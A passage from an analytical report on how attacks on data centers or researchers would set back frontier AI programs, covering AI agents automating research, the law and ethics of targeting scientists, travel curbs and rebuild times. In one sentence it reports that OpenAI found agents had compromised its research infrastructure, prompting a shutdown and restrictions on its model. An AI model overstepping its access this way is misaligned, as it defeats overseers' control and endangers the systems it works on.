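| Epoch AI, fast end | 5 months | 12 times |
| Meta's claim | 3.6 months | 32 times |

These estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Epoch's judges a decade of models by how well they predict text, so it misses later gains from reinforcement learning. Meta's rests on a single comparison with a weak model, so it is probably a poor guide to the field. But even the slowest rate in the table would more than double costs for a team that had made no progress.

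A surviving team would keep learning to some extent, since its members could read new papers, study open models and test ideas in small runs. They would mainly miss what their rivals kept secret and what can be learned only with a large cluster. Hiring one person from an undamaged company might recover some of that knowledge.

Progress elsewhere would also reduce the compute needed to rebuild a lost model. On Epoch's central estimate, a program that had kept up with the field could match its lost model after 18 months with about a fifth of the original compute. A program that had kept its files but not its experts would still need the full amount if it followed the old recipe, so up-to-date staff would be worth as much to it as a data center nearly five times the size.

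## Whether AI systems are taking over what researchers know

Staff matter that much only while they know the newest methods and the program's files don't contain them. Anthropic and OpenAI give a growing share of their research to AI agents, which use a language model to write code, run experiments and read the results for hours at a time. If agents can do what researchers do, a backup could save much of a program's know-how. This holds only if the agents do more than write code quickly and the program has machines to run them on.

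### What the companies count

Most of the evidence that AI systems are taking over what researchers know comes from AI companies measuring themselves. Anthropic published figures in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). OpenAI published its own in *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

| Company and date of the figure | What it counts | Result |
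|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Lines of code merged into production that its records attribute to its model, Claude | Over 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025 |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | AI research and development that Claude "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
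| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | Agents' running time, in eight-hour days, for each day of human work | 3.1 days |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Whether it has an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Yes, by its own measurements |

Anthropic's 80% figure is probably too low as a count of lines, because its records miss some of Claude's work and people didn't write some of the remaining code either. But lines of code are weak evidence of who decided what to build, and Anthropic admits that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

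The 26% figure bears more directly on who has the knowledge. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic used Slack messages and other records to rate its own work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (AI working with no human involved). The 26% is the share at level 4, where Claude leads the work. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at level 5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk.

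OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days can also be misleading. OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers, and a night an agent spends on a poor idea adds as much to the total as a night it spends solving a problem.

### Where people still step in

Agents can now do some of the fault-finding that used to depend on experienced engineers. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little beyond access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. Anthropic chose the example, but it is the same kind of work as the hunt for the PyTorch bug in GPT-4.5.

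OpenAI's figures for everyday tasks are less impressive. Over about six months, someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI counts a one-line correction the same as a long intervention, so we can't tell from the figure how much help the agents needed. But on many tasks, someone had to notice that the agent was going wrong.

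The best evidence of agents doing research by themselves is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

*(P − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

Here *P* is the result they achieved, the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and they designed every experiment. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A damaged program would need its researchers for the same kind of work, deciding what to try next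 and judging whether a result from a small run would hold in a large one.

Anthropic also tested this kind of judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If those rates hold generally, Claude's suggestions would be better more than half the time only if researchers took a wrong turn at more than two thirds of such moments, which they presumably don't.

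The companies' own data suggest that agents now carry out much of the research but direct little of it. OpenAI finds that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what its agents write. If this division of work lasts, a program that lost many of its engineers could recover with the help of agents, but the few people who choose the experiments would be as hard to replace as before.

### How much faster the research goes

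In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Later evidence points to a larger effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the main result, published on 5 November, that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

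The two findings are closer than they look. If AI accounts for just over half of the extra 0.9, it raised the pace to about 1.45 times its earlier level, and the earlier pace already included some help from AI. But METR is more worried than Anthropic was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

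Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without AI. By the autumn, staff using the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive. Such surveys are weak evidence, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier one at Anthropic for its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty people have in judging their own productivity gains. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to use the amount of code instead of opinions. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

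Even if the staff were right about themselves, the laboratory would speed up by much less. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains why. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and the remainder goes at its old speed, the whole speeds up by

*1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)*

If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast, the laboratory as a whole would work only about 1.85 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. The other half would include waiting for experiments to finish and having people check the results. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

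METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. It was describing a company whose data centers are intact.

### What a backup would hold

A copy of a model can be sent abroad much faster than its makers can leave the country. A trillion-parameter model of two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Researchers may retire, take better offers or forget things while they wait for new machines, but the stored copy will not change.

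But the weights may contain little information specific to one company. GPT-4.5 was not trained on OpenAI's internal code. Agents today can read such code, along with records of past experiments, when they start a task. Without those files, a rescued model would still be very capable but would lack that information. The company needs to back up both the weights and the files, unless it has since trained its models on its own records.

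Agents may also leave better records than people do. An engineer who tries four settings usually remembers the one that worked and tells nobody about the other three. An agent's log can include all four, and Anthropic evidently keeps such logs for at least a while, since Mint reports that a monitoring system reviews the agents' actions afterwards. The logs would preserve some of the knowledge that Collins found experts failed to pass on because they did not realise it mattered. But Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August alone, far too many for people to read, so survivors would probably need an agent to search the logs.

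Anthropic's redactions to a METR report are another hint that valuable know-how can be written down. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publishing it risked giving others a roadmap. If he is right, part of what makes Anthropic fast is explicit knowledge that it keeps secret, and one safe copy would preserve it. But Anthropic's rivals are experienced laboratories, and a roadmap that helps them might be of little use to beginners. Anthropic also had a commercial reason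 to redact.

### The agents need the machines

An attack on data centers would eliminate much of the agents' labor as well as the capacity to train models, but a few agents would be easy to keep running. The 800 hours of agent work in the April experiment cost about $18,000 in compute, or $22.50 an hour. At that price, running 300 agents around the clock would cost about $59 million a year, which a government or a large company could pay.

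In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. At the same price, running that many for a year would cost about $5.9 billion. That estimate is rough, because models differ and the $18,000 presumably paid for experiments as well as for running the agents. Still, running that many agents would take surviving chips that hospitals, banks and the next training run would also need.

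OpenAI went through a mild version of this in the summer of 2026, with its buildings undamaged. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and the compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply. In August it restricted Astra, its most capable model, to higher-security research environments. Over the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by a further 59%, but researchers moved other models onto the free chips, which offset about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently adapt quickly when they lose their best model but keep their machines. After an attack they might have the opposite problem. Even if a copy of the best model survived, borrowed or requisitioned machines might not be secure enough to run it.

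A damaged program could instead use a public model, either renting one from an undamaged company or running an open-weight one itself. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that publicly available models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. The program would still lose the advantage its private models gave it, which may be considerable. The case for acceleration in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* rests partly on private models, because someone who looked only at released ones could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

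The more work agents do, the more a strike on data centers reduces the output of the surviving staff. If agents had doubled the pace of research and the strike removed them all, researchers who waited 18 months for a new site would complete at most what used to take them nine months. They would probably complete less, because they would also be short of chips for experiments. Anthropic expects that if a program's research were fully automated, its pace would depend entirely on compute and on gains in how efficiently the systems use it.

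### Skills that the staff stop using

People who lost their agents would have to do the work themselves, and some are already out of practice. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude writes it as well as they do.

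Nobody seems to have measured how much skill these employees have lost. A few months is short compared with the decade over which Iraq's teams decayed, and engineers who review code every day are still practising part of the job. The amount of code that survivors inherit might cause them more trouble than lost skill. A laboratory that produces code at eight times its former rate soon has a great deal that its staff have reviewed but did not write, and no survivor will remember why it was written that way.

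Researchers are also asking colleagues for help less often. In 2026, attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Messages to one of the main internal support channels fell too. An Anthropic employee described the same change as the loss of small favors between people. Asking less saves everyone trouble in normal times, but Collins's laser builders learned through visits and calls of this kind, so senior staff are probably passing on less of what they know.

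### Whether a model could train new staff

The researchers who stopped going to office hours were presumably getting their answers from agents, so models already do some of the teaching. A surviving model could explain the code to recruits, set them exercises on a few hundred chips and review their results. It could teach as many recruits as its chips could serve. It might explain documented work better than a busy senior engineer would.

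Claude would be a worse teacher of the things it does badly, such as research judgement. Its suggestions rarely beat a researcher's good decisions, so a recruit who learned only from Claude would have a mediocre example to imitate. The recruit would also have to know when to overrule it. In OpenAI's data, the people who intervened in the longer tasks were its own researchers, who could tell that something was wrong. Beginners are the least likely to notice, and they might follow an agent into an expensive mistake like the flawed SmolLM3 run, in which every score was rising despite the flaw. A few experienced survivors could help a lot by supervising many recruits and their agents at once.

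Nobody seems to have tried Collins's test on beginners taught by an AI tutor. A company could do this without risking a frontier run by having the beginners train a model the size of SmolLM3.

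## The law, ethics and side effects of attacking scientists

Even if a government could delay a rival's AI program by killing its researchers, the killings might be unlawful or wrong, and the response might harm the government more than the delay helped it. Lawyers and philosophers have mostly debated these questions about nuclear scientists, but since the Iran war of 2026 some lawyers have also written about the staff of AI companies.

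### Weapons scientists in wartime

In a war between states, each side may attack the other's soldiers but not its civilians. Civilians lose this protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". This wording comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Israel nor Iran is a party to it, but most lawyers think the rule binds every state as customary law. The treaty doesn't define direct participation, so lawyers disagree about whether designing a weapon counts.

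The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, consulted experts over five years and published its own interpretation in 2009. It is not binding, but lawyers usually start from it. An act is direct participation only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
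- It causes that harm directly.
- Its purpose is to support one side in the conflict at the other's expense.

Work on a bomb can meet the first and last conditions fairly easily, so the argument is about direct causation. The ICRC requires the harm to follow in one causal step, so it treats research and weapons design as indirect participation unless they are an integral part of a specific military operation. It makes no difference how badly the army needs the work, since otherwise anyone who fed or financed an army would also be a target. One of several lookouts in an ambush takes a direct part even if the others could manage without him, but the people who made the ammunition do not, although nobody could fight without it.

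The ICRC noted in a footnote that its experts generally thought civilian scientists kept their protection, but that some wondered whether this could hold when one person's expertise was "of very exceptional and potentially decisive value" to the outcome of a war. The footnote's example was the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War.

Michael Schmitt of the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in those meetings, gives this doubt more weight. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), published five days after Israel's first strikes on Iran, he argues that whether a person is a lawful target depends on how critical their work is to the use of force. Merely possessing a nuclear weapon limits what an enemy dares to do, and nobody can build one without scientists. He also cites Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, who thought a civilian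 might be a lawful target if he was exempt from military service because he was more useful in his job. Schmitt leans towards thinking Israel's attacks on the scientists were lawful, but says he does not have enough facts, since the answer depends on how advanced the program was, what each person did and whether they knew its purpose.

Marten Zwanenburg, a Dutch professor of military law, reached the opposite conclusion a day later in the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025). He quotes the record of a 2006 meeting where several experts insisted that there had been a consensus since the Second World War that nuclear weapons experts do not take a direct part in hostilities, whatever their value. He also doubts that any scientist today matters as much as Robert Oppenheimer did. Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor*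 (2025), call the deliberate killing of such scientists a war crime. They describe the American position that key weapons scientists are "quasi-combatants" as a minority view.

The legal journal *JUSTICE* counts nuclear scientists who worked for Iran's defence ministry as direct participants in hostilities. Their employer could also matter because an enemy may attack members of the armed forces at any time, whatever their duties. Everyone on Israel's list had worked for a military research organisation, but neither Zwanenburg nor Dumont and Budelmann found evidence that the dead were members of the armed forces.

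Most of the experts therefore reject the idea that scientists are lawful targets. Even those who would allow an exception have to show that the person was nearly irreplaceable. If many others could do a scientist's work, killing him would be unlawful and achieve little. An attacker could therefore misuse the claim that a few dozen people hold the secrets of frontier AI to argue that those people had lost their protection.

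The exception also covers only what people are doing now, while an attacker who wants to destroy know-how is worried about what they might do later. A retired weapons designer, for example, still has much of his skill but is no longer doing anything the exception covers.

Buildings lose their protection more easily than people do. An arms factory is generally a lawful target, but its workers are not, and an enemy may not attack them on their way to work. If they are inside the factory during an attack, the attacker must weigh their expected deaths against the military advantage.

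### Killings outside war

Scientists were killed in Iran between 2010 and 2020, when the country was not openly at war with any of the states suspected of the killings. Human rights law applies in peacetime and generally allows a government to use lethal force only when nothing else will stop an imminent threat to life. A scientist whose weapon might be ready in some years does not pose such a threat. Opinio Juris' *Is Killing Iranian Nuclear Scientists Terrorism?* (2012) concludes that such killings would be illegal in peace and in war, and adds that an intelligence service has even less right to carry them out than an army.

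Pomerantz (2020) reports in *Is Killing Iran’s Nuclear Scientists a War Crime?* that the European Union condemned the 2020 killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as a "criminal act". John Brennan, a former director of the CIA, also called it a "criminal act" and warned that it risked "lethal retaliation".

It can be hard to tell which body of law applies. Israel and Iran had fired on each other in October 2024, so some lawyers might say a war was already under way in June 2025. Zwanenburg doubts this, because more than six months had passed without fighting. He thinks the law of war covers even the first strike of a new conflict, though others think it applies only after that strike.

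Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage each other's AI projects before any war had begun. On a widely held view, one state's use of armed force against another is enough to start an armed conflict, so the law of war would apply if a state bombed another's data center. Secretly killing a researcher in peacetime would be unlawful, however much the researcher knew. Whether a state may start a war is a separate legal question from whom it may attack once the war has begun.

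### Employees of AI companies

On 31 March 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards named eighteen American companies, including Microsoft and Google, as "legitimate targets" and told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces. Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral researcher in law, examines this claim in *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), using Palantir, whose software helps the US military find targets, as an example.

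She concludes that most of Palantir's employees keep their protection. Engineers who build its general AI infrastructure keep it because they only add to the capacity of the armed forces. An engineer who operates the targeting software during the campaign against Iran may lose protection while doing so, even without knowing which strikes will follow. The same does not apply to someone who uses the company's software to run a hospital system.

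By this reasoning, researchers who train a general-purpose model should also keep their protection. Their work is even further from an attack than a bomb designer's, since most of their customers are civilians and the model is not designed to harm one side in a war. According to Keskin Kalyon, Palantir's chief executive has confirmed that Anthropic's Claude is part of the systems his company supplies for the Iran war. Under the ICRC's test, this doesn't make Claude's developers participants in the strikes. Employees whom a company sent to adapt a model for a particular operation might lose their protection.

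Lawyers who advise companies are less confident that an enemy would respect the distinction. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that an aggressive adversary may call employees participants in hostilities if they refine AI models that identify military targets. It advises companies to tell staff how their public statements could be misread, and to say publicly what they will not do for governments. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* reports that experts at the Lieber Institute consider the rule's application to AI developers "deeply ambiguous".

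Schmitt's test would give AI researchers less protection than the ICRC's. Keskin Kalyon objects that any specialist whose skill was vital to a state's military success could become a target under it. A government that thought the first country to build human-level AI would dominate all others could describe almost any leading researcher that way. But a researcher who was not knowingly working for the military would probably not meet Schmitt's own conditions either.

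### The moral argument

The strongest moral case for attacking scientists is that it might kill fewer people than the alternatives. Bombing a plant kills guards, cleaners and perhaps people living nearby, and a war could kill thousands. The scientists, unlike most of these people, may have chosen to make a weapon that threatens another country. The article *Assassination* observes that contemporary just war theories allow civilians who are responsible for an unjust threat to be treated partly as combatants, even though the law classes them as civilians. Schmitt argues that if civilians lose their protection by taking part in a weapons effort, more of them will keep away from it.

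The comparison of deaths depends on what happens next. Suppose that killing *k* people lowers the probability of a war by *d*, and that the war would kill *N* people. Counting deaths alone, the killings save lives only if

*d × N > k*

If killing 20 people lowers the probability of a war that would kill 20,000 by more than a tenth of a percentage point, it can be expected to save more lives than it takes. But if the killings raise that probability by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of deaths rises from 20 to 40. Nobody can predict the chance of war that precisely, or even be sure that the killings would lower it.

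The argument also holds only if the killings replace something worse. In June 2025 and again in 2026, Israel attacked scientists and bombed nuclear sites in the same campaign. The earlier killings in Iran did not prevent war, though they may have postponed it.

Killing a scientist at home can also kill innocent people, such as the wife of one man on Israel's target list in June 2025. If a government knows in advance that families will die, it cannot defend the killings by pointing to the scientists' guilt alone.

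Attacks on scientists also have no obvious stopping point. If a senior designer is a target because of what he knows, then so are the deputy who has learned it, the student who is learning it and the teacher who could train another designer. As the attacks spread, they become more like the war they were supposed to avoid.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. Saddam Hussein had imprisoned Jafar Dhia Jafar before putting him back to work on Iraq's nuclear program. Schmitt thinks a coerced scientist can legally be a direct participant in hostilities, but a moral argument based on free choice would excuse him. Most AI researchers are not making weapons. The same model might help a chemist find a drug and an army plan an attack, and its makers may have little control over who uses it. Holding these researchers responsible for a threat means blaming them for what their government might one day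 do.

Tobey thinks that legal and moral objections weigh against assassinations, but that a state will probably ignore them if it believes its existence is at stake.

### Retaliation, determination and secrecy

Iran's threat against the American companies shows how widely retaliation can spread. *IRGC Threatens 18 US Firms as Middle East Conflict Deepens*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy company facilities "in exchange for every assassination in Iran". Quartz reports that the threat concerned sites in the Middle East and that the assassinations included those of Iran's supreme leader and a senior commander. Iran was responding to attacks on leaders rather than scientists, but its threat put office workers at commercial firms at risk. Intel took steps to protect its staff in the region.

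Attacks on data centers have already led to attacks on other data centers. Hickey and colleagues report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran a few days after Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf. A state that began killing AI researchers would have to expect attacks on its own researchers, who work in ordinary offices and often travel to conferences.

Killing scientists can also make a government more determined to build a weapon and less willing to allow outside monitoring. Iran's law of December 2020, passed after Fakhrizadeh's death, raised enrichment. Agahi explains that it also called for more advanced centrifuges and for less international monitoring unless Iran received sanctions relief. The International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew its inspectors after the June 2025 attacks made inspection too dangerous.

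A similar loss of information would be a problem for MAIM, because states can deter a dangerous AI project only if they can see it. Researchers who feared assassination would stop publishing under their own names and stop talking to colleagues at other companies. Outsiders would then know less about how close a program was to success, and might mistake an ordinary project for an aggressive one.

Frightened experts may also leave and take their skill with them. This helps the attacker if they give up the work or move to a friendly country. But if they sell their services to a third country, as German rocket engineers did to Egypt, the attacker will have spread the know-how it wanted to destroy.

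### Giving experts other work

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States faced the danger that weapons scientists would sell their knowledge, even though it had not attacked anyone. Alongside its Nunn–Lugar program, which paid to secure and dismantle weapons, it supported civilian work for former weapons scientists, partly through the International Science and Technology Center. Agahi points out that this support was expected to give the scientists less reason to sell what they knew, not to make them forget it.

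It is hard to measure how well this worked, because nobody can count the sales that would have happened without it. The approach also needed the cooperation of governments that had inherited the scientists and could not afford to pay them. A country whose data centers had just been bombed would be very unlikely to let the attacker fund its researchers. The idea could work better in an agreement under which states that limited their largest training runs also paid the affected researchers to work on something else, such as safety or medicine.

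A state can recruit a rival's researchers without killing anyone or getting the rival government's consent. Every researcher who emigrates is a loss to one program and may be a gain to another. But the recruiting state can't be sure that a newcomer isn't a spy, and many researchers don't want to leave their families or their country. Their government may also forbid them to go.

### Keeping experts at home

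China has increasingly discouraged or restricted foreign travel by its AI researchers. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, without formally banning such trips. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported that some people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval for any trip abroad. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify it.

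ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) reports that China had long limited travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. China was now also restricting people from private firms, choosing them for their importance to the country rather than their rank or employer. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports.

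China soon extended its travel limits. Rules in force since 15 September allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export or technology trade rules in ways that threaten "industrial or technological security", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Later that month, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

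The government has also drafted export restrictions on model weights and source code, according to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). They would apply above certain thresholds, one of which is 2 trillion parameters for models trained on sensitive data. Open-source technology would be exempt. Together, the two policies would cover both the know-how that people carry and the files that companies export.

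Bloomberg's sources thought the travel limits were meant to stop leaks of technology, and nobody has reported that China was preparing for an attack. But the limits would help a damaged program keep its researchers. If China lost its largest data centers, the researchers could not simply move to a country with working data centers. The government could assign them to surviving sites and have them teach recruits while it rebuilt.

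Travel limits can also weaken the expertise they are supposed to protect. Only a minority of DeepSeek's core authors had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Researchers who cannot travel learn less from foreign colleagues, and Chinese researchers abroad have a reason not to come home. Iraq barred its nuclear scientists from leaving after 1991, and their skills still decayed. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may emigrate early in their careers. They would be gone before the government considered them important enough to stop.

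## Estimating the setback from losing computers and from losing people

Keeping researchers in the country helps a damaged program only if they get machines to work on before their knowledge goes out of date. A rough estimate of the setback therefore needs to include how long it takes to replace the machines, how much skill the staff lose while they wait, and how long newcomers need to learn the missing skills. The evidence on replacing machines is much better than the evidence on how people lose and learn these skills.

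### How long new machines take

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, opened Colossus, a data center in Memphis with 100,000 chips. Fortune (2024) reported Musk's claim that the job took 122 days from start to finish. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, xAI moved into a closed Electrolux factory, so it already had a building, an advantage most builders lack. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* claims that the company then doubled the site to 200,000 chips in 92 days. But the same page gives 276 days from breaking ground to the full 200,000, which is 62 more than the two claims combined. Nine months is the safer figure for the larger site.

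The construction time of the next data center, Colossus 2, is easier for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which relies on satellite images and company documents, dates the land clearing to the end of February 2025 and the first working cluster to that October. Bisnow had reported that the site took six months to reach 200 megawatts. Epoch's image from September 2025 shows enough cooling for 200 megawatts, but several gas turbines were not fully connected. Bisnow also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that other large training clusters took around 15 months.

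Construction has been slower in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips. For large American sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a wide range of actual and projected construction times.

| Site | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Start of work to 100,000 chips, in an existing factory (xAI's claim) | 4 months |
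| Colossus | Groundbreaking to 200,000 chips (xAI's claim) | 9 months |
| Colossus 2 | Land clearing to the first 239 megawatts | Under 8 months |
| Colossus 2 | Land clearing to 946 megawatts | 15.5 months |
| Huawei Horinger | Land clearing to the first 42 megawatts | 20 months |
| Large American sites | Start of construction to 1 gigawatt, including cooling | 1 to 3.6 years |

A program also has to get chips. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*, which relays Taiwanese press reports from late 2026, gives waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new orders of one leading Nvidia chip and 14 to 26 weeks for another. These waits would not delay an 18-month construction project, because building can continue while the chips are on order. They would matter to a program that found an empty factory and had it ready in four months. Orders already under way still arrive as normal,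 so a government might shorten the wait by taking over another buyer's order.

Replacing the computers would take a very large order, since Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for one gigawatt of servers costs about $30 billion. Martin (2026) reports in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that Nvidia expects supply to fall short of demand by roughly $100 billion next year. A state that relied on Huawei would probably wait longer. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei, and that it will still have 11 times as much in 2028.

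Power is another constraint. xAI got electricity quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. But RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that generating power on site does not avoid shortages, because it needs many of the same components as the grid.

All these figures come from peacetime. The best evidence of how long repair takes after an attack comes from Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. At the end of April 2026, two months after the first Iranian strikes, Amazon expected restoring its services in the United Arab Emirates to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September it was still replacing equipment there. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*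 (2026) reports that Amazon had by then given up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, at least ten months after the first damage.

Nobody has reported that Amazon lost any expertise, yet it could not restore full service in six months. It may not have rushed, because most of its Bahrain customers had moved elsewhere before damage to a second zone took the whole region offline in April, and rebuilding within range of further strikes made little sense. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant designs for a major AI project. Such sites would presumably take longer to build than Colossus did.

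A program may not have to wait for new data centers to be built. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for their computers, and the five largest account for about 28% of that. A government that lost its biggest sites could try to move training to others, though these belong to competing companies with their own customers.

### A simple estimate

Let *M* be the number of months until the program again has the machines it needs, and *R* the number of months it needs to restore its expertise. If newcomers can learn everything while builders replace the machines, the setback is the longer of the two:

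*S = max(M, R)*

If they can learn only on the new machines, the times add:

*S = M + R*

The truth is probably somewhere between, because newcomers can learn only part of the work on a small cluster.

To estimate *R*, assume that capable people with machines, but with no records and no experienced colleagues, would need 36 months to learn the work. Assume also that files preserve half of the know-how, which cuts the time to 18 months, and that a program loses 30% of its remaining expertise in each year that its machines are out of action, because people leave or fall behind. If *k* is the share of expertise that survives the attack and *y* is the number of idle years, the program is left with

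*E = k × 0.7ʸ*

If *u* is the unwritten share of the know-how, restoring the rest takes

*R = 36 × u × (1 − E)*

months.

These inputs are all estimates. With experienced recruits, Meta's rebuilt laboratory took about ten months to release a model, and Thinking Machines had released no model of its own after almost a year. So 18 months for newcomers with good files is plausible but could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The 30% figure may suit companies whose staff can resign, but it is probably too high for a government that can forbid resignations.

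### Three cases

The cases below set *M* at 18 months, a little longer than Colossus 2 needed. In the first, the attack destroys the machines but harms no staff. In the second, the machines survive but 80% of the expertise is lost. The third combines both losses.

| Case | Expertise left when machines are available | Setback if newcomers learn during the wait | Setback if they must wait for machines |
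|---|---|---|---|
| Compute lost, staff intact | 59% | 18 months | 25 months |
| Staff depleted, compute intact | 20% | 14 months | 14 months |
| Both lost | 12% | 18 months | 34 months |

On these numbers, losing the machines would delay the program longer than losing most of the staff. That result depends almost entirely on *M*. If the government could requisition enough machines within six months, losing the original ones would set the program back six to nine months, while losing the staff would still set it back 14 months.

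Losing the staff as well as the computers adds more than eight months to the setback if their replacements can't learn while the program waits for new computers, and nothing if they can. The setback therefore depends heavily on whether the program still has a modest cluster for teaching and people who know enough to teach on it.

The estimate's weakest assumption is that expertise is lost gradually, although a skill that only one person has can be lost at once. The estimate also leaves out hiring from undamaged companies and help from AI agents. Both would shorten *R*, though the agents would need some of the surviving chips.

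### How much know-how the files preserve

The 50% written share is the most arbitrary assumption, and people who disagree about the effects of an attack often disagree about this share. The next table varies it and holds the other numbers fixed. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure assumes newcomers learn during the wait, and the higher figure assumes they learn afterwards.

| Share written down | Compute lost, staff intact | Staff depleted, compute intact | Both lost |
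|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18–19 months | 3 months | 18–21 months |
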